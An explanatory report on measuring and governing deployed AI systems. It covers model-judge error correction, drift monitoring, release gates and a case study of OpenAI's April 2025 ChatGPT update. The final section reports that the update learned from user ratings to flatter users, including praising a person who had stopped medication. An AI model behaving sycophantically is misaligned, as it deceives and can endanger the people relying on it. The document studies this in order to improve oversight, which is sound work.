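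The current equivalent is ASSERT, an open-source tool that Microsoft released in June 2026. According to Microsoft's *Turn specs into evals for any agent with ASSERT*, a developer supplies a written policy, and the software uses the method of Agarwal and colleagues to draft a definition from it. Experts can edit the resulting list of permitted and forbidden behaviours. ASSERT then generates test cases across the conditions the developer specifies, runs them, and has a model judge label each one and cite the part of the policy behind its verdict.

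ASSERT also records intermediate steps, such as which documents the system retrieved. The benefits office could use this record to find out why its chatbot gave an old payment rate. Updating the document collection would help if the chatbot retrieved an old page, but not if it retrieved the right page and misread it.

In Microsoft's internal tests, ASSERT's cases covered about 1.2 times as much of the intended behaviour as those from a comparable in-house method. Microsoft acknowledges that vague policies still produce vague tests, and that simulated conversations can miss failures that appear in real use. For example, a simulated claimant probably writes clear questions, while a real one may ask about three benefits at once and forget to mention that a partner has just moved in.

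Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) reports that the company carried out nearly 2,500 pre-release reviews of generative AI products and features in the year to June 2026, and that its central testing platform now measures more kinds of risk. So this kind of testing is fairly routine there, although the number of reviews doesn't show how many products changed because of them.

### Labelling the answers

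If an adviser needs five minutes to check an answer against the rulebook, 2,000 answers will take about 167 hours, or more than four working weeks. The office therefore uses a model as the judge and gives it each question and answer, the relevant rules and the labelling instructions.

Magooda and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge by having both it and people rate 266 answers from 1 to 5 for whether they followed from the documents supplied. The ratings were identical for 60% of answers and within one point of each other for 80.5%. In its 2026 tests of more than ten kinds of behaviour, Microsoft found that judges typically agreed with people 80–90% of the time, while people agreed with each other about 90% of the time. Judges seem to have improved, but the tasks were different, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

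Agreement is also a poor guide when defects are rare. Suppose that 1.9% of the chatbot's answers are wrong. A useless judge that approves everything will agree with a careful human on the other 98.1%. Now take a judge that catches 80% of the wrong answers and correctly passes 98.5% of the right ones:

0.019 × 0.80 + 0.981 × 0.985 ≈ 0.981

It also agrees with the human 98.1% of the time. The office needs two separate figures to tell the judges apart. Sensitivity is the share of wrong answers that a judge flags, and specificity is the share of right answers that it passes. The office can estimate both by having advisers label a calibration set of answers and comparing their labels with the judge's.

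*Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that checked AI agents handling transactions for real users, and put its sensitivity at about 0.2. In one test the judge flagged nothing. A reported defect rate near zero from a judge this weak is almost no evidence that the system works.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

The office's judge flags 60 of the 2,000 answers, or 3.0%. Some of those flags are false alarms, and the judge has also missed some wrong answers. If π is the true share of wrong answers, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity, the share that the judge flags should on average be

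p = Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π)

The first term is the wrong answers that the judge catches, and the second is the right answers that it flags by mistake. Solving for π gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for model judges:

π = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98.5%, the office gets

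(0.03 + 0.985 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.985 − 1) = 0.015 / 0.785 ≈ 0.019

About 1.9% of the answers, or 38 of them, were wrong. The judge caught roughly 30 of these, missed 8, and flagged another 30 that were correct. An adviser who reads the flagged answers should expect half of them to be correct.

The office sampled only 2,000 answers, so it should report a range as well. If it knows the judge's error rates exactly, the 95% interval is

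0.019 ± 1.96 × √(0.03 × 0.97 / 2000) / 0.785

which runs from roughly 1.0% to 2.9%. But the office doesn't know the judge's error rates exactly, because it estimated them from a calibration set. Lee and colleagues give a variance that includes this uncertainty. Here n is the number of answers that the judge labelled, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of wrong and right answers in the calibration set:

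variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − π)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + π² Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

If the advisers labelled 100 wrong answers and 400 right ones, the interval would run from about 0.1% to 3.7%, or from 0% to 3.6% with Lee and colleagues' adjustment for small samples. The office could no longer say confidently whether its chatbot is nearly perfect or gets one answer in 30 wrong.

Most of the extra width comes from the middle term, because the judge made only six false alarms on the 400 right answers, too few to estimate a rate precisely. With 2,000 right answers in the calibration set, the interval would shrink to about 0.7% to 3.1%. Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling a small pilot set, perhaps ten answers of each kind, and using the results to decide which kind to label more of.

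If the advisers had labelled 500 randomly chosen answers themselves, without the judge, a finding of 1.9% would have had an interval of about 0.7% to 3.1%. That is narrower than the range they got from the judge after labelling 500 answers to calibrate it, so the judge may not be worth using for a single measurement of a rare defect.

The judge is worth more when the office measures repeatedly. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that a team can in principle reuse one calibration set for several systems, as long as the judge makes errors at the same rates on all of them. Under that assumption, comparing two versions of the chatbot is also easier than measuring either one:

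π₂ − π₁ = (p₂ − p₁) / (Se + Sp − 1)

The false alarms on right answers mostly cancel out, so errors in the estimate of specificity do much less damage.

The correction assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) relied on this assumption when it used GPT-5.4 to decide whether comments from different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. The model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones in a calibration set, and the researchers used those rates to correct its labels on 65,704 pairs. The assumption is riskier for the benefits office, because its chatbot keeps changing. A new version might make mistakes that sound more plausible. The judge would then miss more of them, and the corrected error rate could fall while the advice got worse. The errors in the calibration set may also be easier to catch than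 typical ones. At an error rate of 2%, the advisers would have to read about 5,000 random answers to find 100 wrong ones, so they would probably take some from complaints or make some up.

The correction also becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because the denominator is then close to zero. If the office's judge had a sensitivity of only 20% and a specificity of 98.5%, the same 60 flags would imply that 8.1% of the answers were wrong. If the specificity were one point lower, at 97.5%, the estimate would drop to 2.9%. With such a judge, the office would do better to improve it than to correct its results.

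### Sample sizes and false alarms

A month later, the office wants to know whether a new version of the chatbot is worse than the old one. It would like an 80% chance of noticing if the share of wrong answers rises from 2% to 3%, using a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. The usual formula for the number of answers per version is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.97) / (0.03 − 0.02)² ≈ 3,800

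This assumes perfect labels. With the office's judge, the flagged share would rise only from about 3.1% to 3.9%, so the office would need about 8,500 answers per version to detect the change. If it tested 500 answers per version, it would notice the change only about one time in six, even with perfect labels. A rise from 2% to 3% means 50% more wrong answers, so the office ought to care about it.

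Frequent testing creates the opposite problem. If the office runs an independent test every day at the 5% level and the chatbot never changes, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79

The same thing happens on a single day if the office tests ten metrics in three languages, although those tests are rarely independent. Engineers who spend a month investigating false alarms will probably start to ignore alarms.

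The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each daily test then uses a level of about 0.17%, and the chance of any false alarm over the month falls to about 5%. However, each test then needs a bigger rise or a bigger sample to raise an alarm. The office could instead follow each alarm with a second test on fresh answers and act only if that test also raises an alarm, which lowers the monthly chance of a false alarm to about 7%. It could also use sequential tests, which keep the overall chance of a false alarm fixed however often the office checks the data, or pool its answers and test once a week.

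### Measuring live traffic

After release, the office can repeat the procedure on real conversations. Microsoft recommends using the same evaluator definitions in development and on live traffic, so the results are comparable. The office could have the judge label a sample every night and set an alert for when the result crosses a threshold.

To estimate a defect rate, the office needs a random sample of conversations, even if it also uses a filtered sample to find failures. Microsoft's *Build agents you can trust across any framework* (2026) announced a feature that filters live conversations and evaluates those likely to be most informative. This is a sensible way to find failures efficiently, but the share of failures in such a sample is not an estimate of the share in all conversations. If the filter selects angry users, for example, the chatbot will look worse than it is. Improving the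 filter could then suddenly raise the measured defect rate even if the chatbot hasn't changed.

Labels are expensive, so teams also watch for drift in the inputs, which they can measure without knowing whether any answer was right. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI). A team divides the inputs into categories and compares each category's share at the time of testing, eᵢ, with its share now, aᵢ:

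PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

It is zero when the shares are identical and grows as they move apart. Suppose that 50% of the test questions were about housing, 30% about childcare and 20% about disability, and that the live shares are now 40%, 30% and 30%:

PSI = (−0.10 × ln 0.8) + 0 + (0.10 × ln 1.5) ≈ 0.022 + 0.041 = 0.063

By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 is a minor change and one above 0.25 is a major change, so the office would take no action. Whether that is right depends on how much the chatbot's error rate varies by topic. If it gets 1% of housing questions, 2% of childcare questions and 4% of disability questions wrong, its overall error rate has risen from 1.9% to 2.2%. If it got far more disability questions wrong, errors would rise much more at the same PSI.

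The index can also miss drift completely. If the city changes its housing rules and people keep asking the same questions, the PSI stays at zero while many of the answers become wrong. Only labels based on the new rules would reveal the problem.

Other drift statistics have different strengths. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of methods for putting responsible AI into practice. One study deliberately introduced drift during development and compared how well various measures tracked the loss in performance. Some gave an early warning, while others built up steadier evidence of a lasting decline, so the researchers advised teams to run this kind of trial on their own system before choosing one.

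Few teams appear to use such tools, though speed doesn't seem to be the obstacle. Another study in the review combined the PSI with other measures to monitor a system for detecting network intrusions, and this combination detected drift within 18 seconds while the system handled 2,300 requests a second. A study of 53,925 open-source projects found that developers had adopted simple experiment-tracking tools far more often than drift-monitoring tools. A smaller study of 85 projects that used software libraries for things like fairness and privacy found that even these rarely logged fairness measures or results for separate groups. Companies' private code may be different.

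### When the true outcome comes late or never

An adviser can check the chatbot's answer against the rulebook the same afternoon, but for many AI systems the right answer depends on a later event that may never happen. Suppose the office skipped the labelling and used the outcomes of actual claims instead. If the chatbot wrongly told people to apply, their claims would be rejected a few months later. If it wrongly told people not to apply, they would never file a claim, and the office would have nothing to compare with the advice. The metric would therefore miss the second kind of error, which is probably the more harmful.

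Acting on a prediction can also hide whether it was right. Nirujan and colleagues give the example of a hospital system that predicts which patients are in danger. If doctors treat a patient because of a warning and the patient stays well, the warning may have been a false alarm or it may have saved the patient's life. The hospital could find out by ignoring some warnings at random, but this would often be unethical.

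When outcomes are missing in radiology, hospitals can partly substitute the radiologist's report. AI products check medical scans for problems such as bleeding in the brain, and a radiologist normally reads the same scan and writes a report. The American College of Radiology (ACR), the profession's US association, runs a registry called Assess-AI that compares the two. ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs* explain the process. A hospital or clinic submits the AI's result, the text of the report without the patient's identity, and some details about the patient and the scan. The registry sends the report to a language model with a question, such as whether the radiologist reports bleeding inside the skull, and uses the model's output, "positive" or "negative", as the substitute label. It then calculates how often the AI's results match the labels, and shows each site how it compares with similar sites and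 nationally.

ACR calls these labels "surrogate ground truth" because a language model inferred them and no radiologist annotated the scans to produce them. Radiologists have already written the reports, so the registry can check far more scans than anyone could afford to have experts reread. ACR lists a dozen uses for the registry, including detecting collapsed lungs, broken necks and blood clots in the lungs.

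*ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI* (Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten, 2026) describes how a hospital might use the results. If agreement drops after a scanner's software upgrade, staff can filter the results by scanner and software version, see that the drop began with the upgrade, and take this to the AI vendor. They can also open individual cases of disagreement on the hospital's own computers, where a reviewer compares the scan, the report and the AI's output and decides which of the two readings was right. The paper offers these examples as illustrations and gives no figures on how often the registry has detected a failing product. Coombs and Nierengarten work for ACR, and Cook holds a senior role on its informatics commission.

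Agreement with the reports has the same weakness as agreement with a human labeller. Suppose 50 of 1,000 reports mention bleeding, and the AI flags 40 of those scans and 20 others. It disagrees with the reports on 30 scans, so agreement is 97%. An AI that never flagged anything would reach 95%. The hospital therefore needs to look separately at the ten bleeds the AI missed.

The substitute labels can be wrong too. The language model may misread a report, especially one that mentions an old, healed bleed. A radiologist who sees the AI's result before writing the report may be swayed by it, and agreement will then overstate the AI's accuracy. If the radiologist and the AI both miss a bleed, the registry counts the case as a match, and a review of the disagreements won't find it.

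## How do dashboards and release gates turn a number into a decision?

The benefits office estimates that 1.9% of its chatbot's answers are wrong. Someone has to see that figure, judge whether it is good enough, and have the power to hold back a release if it isn't. A dashboard shows people the figure. A release gate can stop a new version automatically, but someone must first decide which versions it should stop.

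### Microsoft's dashboard and scorecard

In December 2021, Microsoft wrote that many companies weren't sure how to cross the "Responsible AI Gap" between principles and action. It offered them guidelines for product leaders, written with Boston Consulting Group, and a Responsible AI dashboard for data scientists and developers. An engineer could use the dashboard to find where a model made most of its errors, compare results between groups of people, and see which inputs most influenced a prediction. In a companion post, Microsoft cautioned that there were "no quick fixes and no silver bullet".

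Microsoft's *Responsible AI Dashboard and Scorecard in Azure Machine Learning* (2022) demonstrates the dashboard on invented data. A model predicts a score from 0 to 10 for each programmer, and those who score 7 or more get access to a language model. One display shows that errors are most common for programmers in Antarctica who don't use certain programming languages and rarely contribute to shared code. Another shows that the model's predictions depend most on whether people indent with tabs or spaces. A third suggests that one low-scoring programmer could score higher by switching to spaces. An engineer would learn that the model is unfair and get a good idea of why.

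The same post introduced the scorecard, a PDF summary that engineers can share with managers and compliance staff. It compares the model's results with targets that the team sets in a configuration file. The sample file sets a target for average error, at most 2 points, but none for fairness. A second sample file defines high-experience programmers as those with more than 5 years and low-experience programmers as those with less than 6.5, so someone with six years belongs to both groups. This may be a mistake, but a manager who reads only the PDF could easily miss such a mistake. Microsoft presents the targets as a way to help people decide whether a model is ready to deploy, and describes no mechanism that would stop deployment if the model misses one.

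Both tools still exist, but Microsoft's attention seems to have shifted to newer tools for AI agents. The dashboard became generally available in November 2022, according to Microsoft, and piwheels' *azureml-responsibleai* lists a new version of Azure's responsible AI package in February 2026. In September 2025, Microsoft's *Responsible AI with Azure* still labelled the scorecard a "preview", more than three years after its launch. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) promotes ASSERT, which tests agents against written policies, and a specification for placing controls at critical points in an agent's work. It also argues that organisations need to be able to intervene in a running system as well as observe it.

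### Release gates written as code

A release gate can be a person with a checklist. Many of the newer designs instead use policy as code, which means that engineers write the rule in a form a computer can check. A program such as Open Policy Agent compares the rule with the files that the tests produced, and the release goes ahead or stops. For the benefits chatbot, the rule might amount to this:

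```
release the new version only if
    a test report exists for this exact version
    the report is less than 14 days old
    the upper bound on wrong answers is at most 2%
    the head of benefits advice has signed the report
```

Requiring a report to exist matters because the evaluation software could crash overnight without recording a failed test, and a gate that looks only for failures would then let the new version through. Nirujan and colleagues describe a "fail-closed" design by Butt and colleagues (2026) that avoids this problem by letting a version move forward only when the required evidence is present and satisfies the rules. The pipeline makes these checks during data preparation, training, validation, release and operation, and keeps signed records of the evidence for later inspection.

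The test results must also come from the exact version being released. Otherwise, an engineer might test the chatbot on Monday, rewrite its instructions on Tuesday and release it on Wednesday with Monday's report. To guard against this, some systems in the review compute a digital fingerprint, a short code based on the model, data and settings. Changing any of these changes the code, so the gate can detect when the released version differs from the tested one.

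Applying every check to every system would be slow, and people would look for ways around it. Eraganeni (2026), another study in the review, proposes adjusting the gate to the risk. High-risk systems would need a fairness evaluation, an explainability check and a person's approval, while low-risk ones would need lighter checks. Microsoft does something similar with people instead of code. In the year to June 2026, it supported more than 450 reviews of what it calls Sensitive Uses, in addition to its far more numerous reviews of generative AI products and features. In any such system, somebody has to assign the risk level, and a team with a deadline has a reason to prefer a low one.

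Gates also have the weaknesses of the measurements they rely on. Bena and colleagues, whose 2026 study is in the same review, showed that rearranging a model judge's prompts and examples can change its verdicts. An unchanged chatbot could therefore pass one day and fail the next. Verdicts could also change if the supplier updates the judge. A careful office would use a fixed version of the judge, repeat borderline tests, and compare the judge with human labellers again after every update.

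A more basic weakness is that the rule is a text file. If the team that wants to release the chatbot can also change 2% to 3%, the gate adds little beyond a record of the change. The gate is more useful if someone outside the team must approve changes to the limit. Even then, it applies only to systems that go through the pipeline, and a chatbot that a department buys with a credit card may never do so.

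### What does a 2% limit mean?

The office's judge flagged 60 of 2,000 answers, which gave the estimate of 1.9% and a range from 1.0% to 2.9%. Whether the chatbot meets a limit of 2% depends on how the office writes the rule, because the estimate is below the limit but the upper end of the range is above it.

A strict rule would release the chatbot only if the upper end of the range is at most 2%, so the office must be fairly sure that the chatbot is good enough. A middle rule would use only the estimate. A lenient rule would block the release only if the lower end is above 2%, so the office must be fairly sure that the chatbot is too bad before blocking it. The table shows how these rules would work with 2,000 test answers if the office knew its judge's error rates exactly.

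| Rule | Most flags that still pass | Chance of passing if 1% of answers are wrong | Chance of passing if 3% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 47 | about 61% | under 0.1% |
| Middle | 61 | about 99% | about 3% |
| Lenient | 78 | almost 100% | about 57% |

With 60 flags, the chatbot fails the strict rule and passes the other two. The strict rule almost never releases a bad chatbot, but about four times in ten it would also block a good one whose error rate is half the limit. The lenient rule would, more than half the time, release a chatbot that makes 50% more errors than the limit allows.

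The right rule depends on what happens to people when the office makes each kind of mistake, so no calculation can settle the choice. If the alternative to the chatbot is a phone line where advisers get 1% of answers wrong, the strict rule looks attractive. If the alternative is last month's chatbot, which got 4% wrong, blocking the new version would leave claimants with about twice as many wrong answers as the new version would give. In that case, the office might do better to compare the two versions and set aside the fixed limit for now.

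The 2% limit is a choice of the same kind. If the chatbot answers 10,000 questions a month, a 2% limit allows up to 200 wrong answers, each of which could lead somebody to miss a payment. A benefits adviser, a claimant and a finance director would probably choose different limits.

The rule also affects how much testing a team will want to do. If the office tested only 200 answers, the range would be much wider, and a chatbot with a 3% error rate would pass under the lenient rule about 95% of the time. A team in a hurry would then have a reason to test as little as possible. Under the strict rule, a small sample makes it harder for a good chatbot to pass, so the team gains from testing more.

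An engineer can make all of these choices in one line of code without noticing that they affect anyone. Do-Ngoc and Carmel's interviews on anti-trafficking systems suggest that this happens easily because people regard such decisions as technical. One advantage of policy as code is that others can read that line, but the head of benefits advice may need someone to explain what "upper bound" means before signing off on it.

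### Alerts, owners and rollback

Once the chatbot is live, no release is waiting for approval, so a bad number has to reach somebody who will act on it. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes seven focus groups with 37 people who work on machine learning at six organisations, mostly in banking, finance and online retail. It classes the monitoring in four of the groups as early-stage, meaning mainly manual, with basic tracking that teams rarely acted on.

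False alarms were part of the problem. One participant said it is easy to see when metrics go up or down, but "they naturally go up or down." Online sales change before a holiday, for example, and a model's predictions change with them. One team therefore took a shift seriously only when several measures moved together, such as a rise in missing data alongside a change in the model's predictions. Nirujan and colleagues warn that repeated alerts with no clear action lead to alert fatigue, and that some teams end up ignoring their monitors or switching them off.

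Another problem was that the cause of an alarm often lay in a different team's work. Data engineers might look after the source tables, machine learning engineers the model, and business analysts the rules that turn its predictions into decisions. One group spent "a pretty busy two weeks" tracing a rise in false positives to a changed setting in how source data came in. The company had recorded the change, but nobody had connected that record to the alarm. In another organisation, a faulty filter removed a quarter of the data, and a participant thought it took a few months for anyone to notice. Much of the effective monitoring was informal. "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool," one participant said, meaning that people got in touch when they saw something odd.

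This works reasonably well when colleagues can see the mistakes. Staff at an online shop will notice that the site is recommending snow boots in July. But when a claimant gets wrong advice and gives up, nobody at the benefits office sees it, so the office can't rely on complaints and needs to assign a specific person to read the alerts.

Some responses can be automatic. GovernAI, a system in the review by Nirujan and colleagues, can quarantine or withdraw a model that breaks a fairness rule. Another study in the review describes an emergency braking system for cars that checks whether the camera image resembles those the model can handle. If it doesn't, the system keeps the model's output from directly controlling the brakes. Automatic retraining is riskier. A participant in Leest and colleagues' study described models that adapted to a temporary event through retraining, then got worse when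 the event ended.

Rollback means restoring the previous version. It works well when the team's own change caused the problem. If a rewritten instruction makes the chatbot less reliable about deadlines, the office can restore the old one within minutes. But if the city has changed its housing rules, the previous version is wrong too, so rolling back won't help claimants. The office would have to switch off housing answers and send people to an adviser until it had updated the documents. The team therefore has to work out the cause, or at least make a good guess, before choosing a remedy.

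### How common are working gates and monitors?

Most of the gates described above are proposals. Nirujan and colleagues narrowed 2,590 search results to 44 studies, many of which present a design or a prototype. Few show long-term use in a real organisation. Relatively few give a concrete way to assign responsibility or build human decisions into the process, so the studies are less useful on people than on software. The review may also understate what companies do, because it would miss any company that runs a good gate but never publishes anything about it. Selecting the studies was difficult too. When two reviewers judged the full papers separately, their agreement was only 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

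Public code shows developers' habits more directly. In *How are MLOps Frameworks Used in Open Source Projects?*, Zampetti, Stocchetti and colleagues (2026) studied eight free tools for managing machine learning. They started with 53,925 projects, but most were tutorials, personal examples or small student and research projects, and the analysis covers 969. Weights & Biases and MLflow, which mainly record training experiments, appeared in 447 and 400 projects. Evidently AI and Deepchecks, which check data and models for problems such as drift, appeared in 23 and 5.

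Only 24 of the 969 projects ran any of the eight tools in their GitHub workflows, the automated steps where a developer would normally put a release gate. One project that classifies fake news checked for drift or falling performance and used the result to start retraining. These figures probably understate what companies do, because many open-source projects have no users to protect and a team can build a gate without any of these tools. They do suggest that developers adopt tools that help them build a model much more readily than tools that might give them a reason to stop.

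*Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 projects chosen for showing some attention to responsible AI, so they should have done better. Their code called special-purpose libraries 5,733 times. Privacy accounted for 5,120 of these calls and fairness for 118, although a few projects with a lot of privacy code could account for much of the difference. Of 382 discussions sampled from the projects' issue pages, 31 concerned responsible AI.

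Even these developers rarely logged fairness or privacy measures. One of them may well have run a fairness test and looked at the result without saving it. Neither a release gate nor an auditor a year later can check a result that nobody saved.

Hospitals provide stronger evidence about practice because their systems are in use and mistakes can injure patients. Nong and colleagues, in a study summarised by the University of Minnesota, analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 US hospitals. About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models, most commonly to forecast inpatients' health. Of those, 61% had evaluated their models for accuracy and 44% for bias. The closest figures from the 2024 survey are 71% for accuracy and 57% for bias, counting hospitals that had evaluated most or all of their models. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, which uses the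 2024 responses, says the question was about evaluation on data from the hospital or its own health system. Local data matters because a model that works in one city's hospitals may do worse on another's patients.

Local testing has become more common, and more than half of the hospitals that use these models now report testing most of them for bias. But the hospitals report this themselves, and one that found a problem and kept using the model would still count as having tested it. In 2024, about three quarters of the hospitals named more than one body as accountable for evaluating their models, and a quarter named four. Several reviewers may catch more problems than one, but with four bodies accountable, it may be unclear which of them can switch a model off.

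The systems are also changing quickly. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from 32% a year earlier. The most common use, at 73% of hospitals, was writing clinical notes from recordings of appointments. A hospital can test a model that predicts readmissions by checking which patients return, but to test a note-writing system, it has to pay people to compare notes with recordings or find a model judge it trusts. Richwine and colleagues expect the pace of adoption to make effective governance harder to develop.

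### What has to exist besides the display

Suppose that on a Friday evening, the nightly sample suggests the benefits chatbot is getting 6% of housing questions wrong. If the office has only a dashboard, a square turns red and nobody sees it until Monday. By then, several hundred claimants may have asked about housing.

For the office to change the chatbot that evening, an alert must reach a particular adviser who knows the subject well enough to read the flagged answers and see that they all quote an old rent limit. The adviser also needs permission to switch off housing answers without first finding the product manager. Claimants need somewhere else to go, such as a phone line with enough staff for the extra calls. The following week, an engineer needs time to correct the documents, test the new version and put it through the release gate, even if that delays a feature promised to the mayor.

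An office can buy or build the alert, the off switch and the gate, which are all software. It also has to arrange staffing, authority and money in advance, because an adviser who must first persuade a manager that 6% is serious will probably also wait until Monday.

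## What happened when a written principle had no metric? The ChatGPT update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI had much of what the benefits office needs: tests before release, staff who tried each new version, data from live use, and the ability to restore an old version in about a day. It still released a ChatGPT update that broke one of its written principles, and it began to withdraw the update four days later. Much of what outsiders know about the episode comes from the company's own review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

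### The principle against flattery

The principle comes from the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, first published in 2024. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the Spec contains hard rules, which users and developers can't override, and a larger set of defaults, which they can. Avoiding sycophancy (flattery and undue agreement) is one of the defaults.

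Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) quotes the principle that the assistant should help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time". The assistant shouldn't change its position on a factual question just to agree with the user. When someone asks for a critique, it should act as a "firm sounding board", not "a sponge that doles out praise". The principle was older than the April update, since The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown up mode* reported the sounding-board wording before OpenAI released GPT-4.5.

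This principle is easier to test than "treat all people fairly". A tester can ask factual questions with and without a mistaken opinion added, and count how often the answer changes. Georgetown Law lists two public datasets for measuring sycophancy, one of them from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. As with the speech recognisers, ways to measure the problem existed, but OpenAI had not included one in its release process.

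### A new reward signal

The update changed GPT-4o, which was then the main model in ChatGPT. To make such an update, OpenAI starts with a model already trained on a large body of data, trains it further on examples of ideal responses, and then uses reinforcement learning. In this last stage, the model generates responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals include whether a response is correct, safe, consistent with the Model Spec and liked by users. The model's final behaviour depends on how much weight each signal gets.

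The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's responses. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

An example with invented numbers shows how that could happen. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan. The primary signal gives an honest critique 0.8 and a flattering response 0.5, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has 30% of the weight, the honest critique scores higher:

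honest: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.74

flattering: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.62

If it has 60% of the weight, the flattering response scores higher:

honest: 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.68

flattering: 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74

The two are level at 50%. Suppose the team makes three separate changes, each adding ten points to the weight of user approval. Any one alone raises the weight from 30% to 40% and looks harmless. Together they raise it to 60%, and the model learns to flatter.

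Something similar may have happened at OpenAI. The update combined several changes, including changes to memory and data freshness, and each had looked beneficial on its own. But OpenAI called this explanation an early assessment, and its review describes no experiment that separates the effect of the thumbs ratings from that of the other changes.

### Four checks before launch

OpenAI's review process in 2025 had four main parts. Offline evaluations tested areas such as mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly dealt with malicious users and some high-stakes topics, such as suicide and health. Expert testers spent time talking to each new model in what the company informally called "vibe checks". In A/B tests, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their preferences between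 pairs of responses, and how much they used the product.

The offline evaluations of the April update generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the hands-on testing did not explicitly cover it, and some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style. No deployment evaluation tracked sycophancy either. OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

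The company then had to decide whether to hold back a model with good results because some testers had a bad feeling about it. It launched the model and later called that decision "the wrong call".

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because OpenAI used thumbs ratings both to help train the model and to help judge whether people liked the result. In the invented example, flattery scored 0.9 on the thumbs signal and the alternative scored 0.6, so a test that counted thumbs would have recorded the flattering model as an improvement. The test could confirm that training had worked as intended, but it was unlikely to reveal that the intention was a mistake. It also measured people's reactions at the time, so it could miss later consequences, such as the failure of a business plan that the model had praised.

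### From launch to rollback

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Finished releasing it and began two days of monitoring |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the model was misbehaving, and changed its standing instructions late that night |
| Monday 28 April | Began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours |
| Friday 2 May | Published its longer review |

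By then users had posted alarming conversations. In one that Georgetown Law cites, a person said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first and shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Only some of them would have talked to the new version during those few days, but even a small share would be a lot of people.

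OpenAI reacted quickly, as supporters of continuous evaluation can fairly point out, but it is unclear whether production monitoring deserves the credit. OpenAI wrote that it had watched early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, but it did not describe any live measure of sycophancy. The problem probably became obvious because people complained, much as the machine learning teams in Leest and colleagues' focus groups often learned of faults from their colleagues. That worked because the flattery was blatant. People who like or believe the flattery have no reason to complain, and Georgetown Law reports a warning from AI experts that more skilful sycophancy would be harder to notice.

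### Missing metric or misplaced trust?

One reading of the case is that OpenAI lacked the right metric. The testers had only an impression, while several other results were favourable. If a tester could have shown that the new model praised bad plans three times as often as the old one, the argument for launching would have looked much weaker. On this view, the remedy is to measure more of the principles.

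Willison (2025), a software developer, drew a different lesson in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post that shares its title with OpenAI's review. He thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to have "let their automated evals and A/B tests overrule those vibe checks". A company can't write a test for every fault in advance, and experienced people sometimes notice faults that nobody thought to test for. A sycophancy metric would prevent a repeat of this mistake, but the next fault might be something else that OpenAI doesn't measure.

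Willison makes a good point, but one failure isn't enough to tell how much weight testers' concerns deserve. That depends on how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine, and OpenAI's review gives no figures for this. If they find something slightly off in most new versions, blocking those versions would stop most releases. The testers in April were also vague, and some were concerned about style. Their warning would have been more useful if OpenAI had asked them to look for sycophancy and record examples.

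Another detail in the review counts against both readings. OpenAI already had evaluations for deception and for hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, but it used them more to track overall progress than to block a launch. It might have used a sycophancy score the same way and launched the model despite a bad result. The score or the testers' doubts could have blocked the launch only if OpenAI had set a limit and someone had been willing to enforce it.

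Other critics blamed the company's priorities. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, criticised a lax release process and a lack of transparency. Georgetown Law recounts that OpenAI had lost many of its safety researchers in the preceding year and had reportedly cut the time for safety testing two weeks before the update. It also notes that AI companies have an incentive to make products that users enjoy. This evidence is circumstantial, since none of it shows that the reviewers of this update were short of time or under pressure to approve it. However, a company is unlikely to describe such pressure in a published account of its own mistake.

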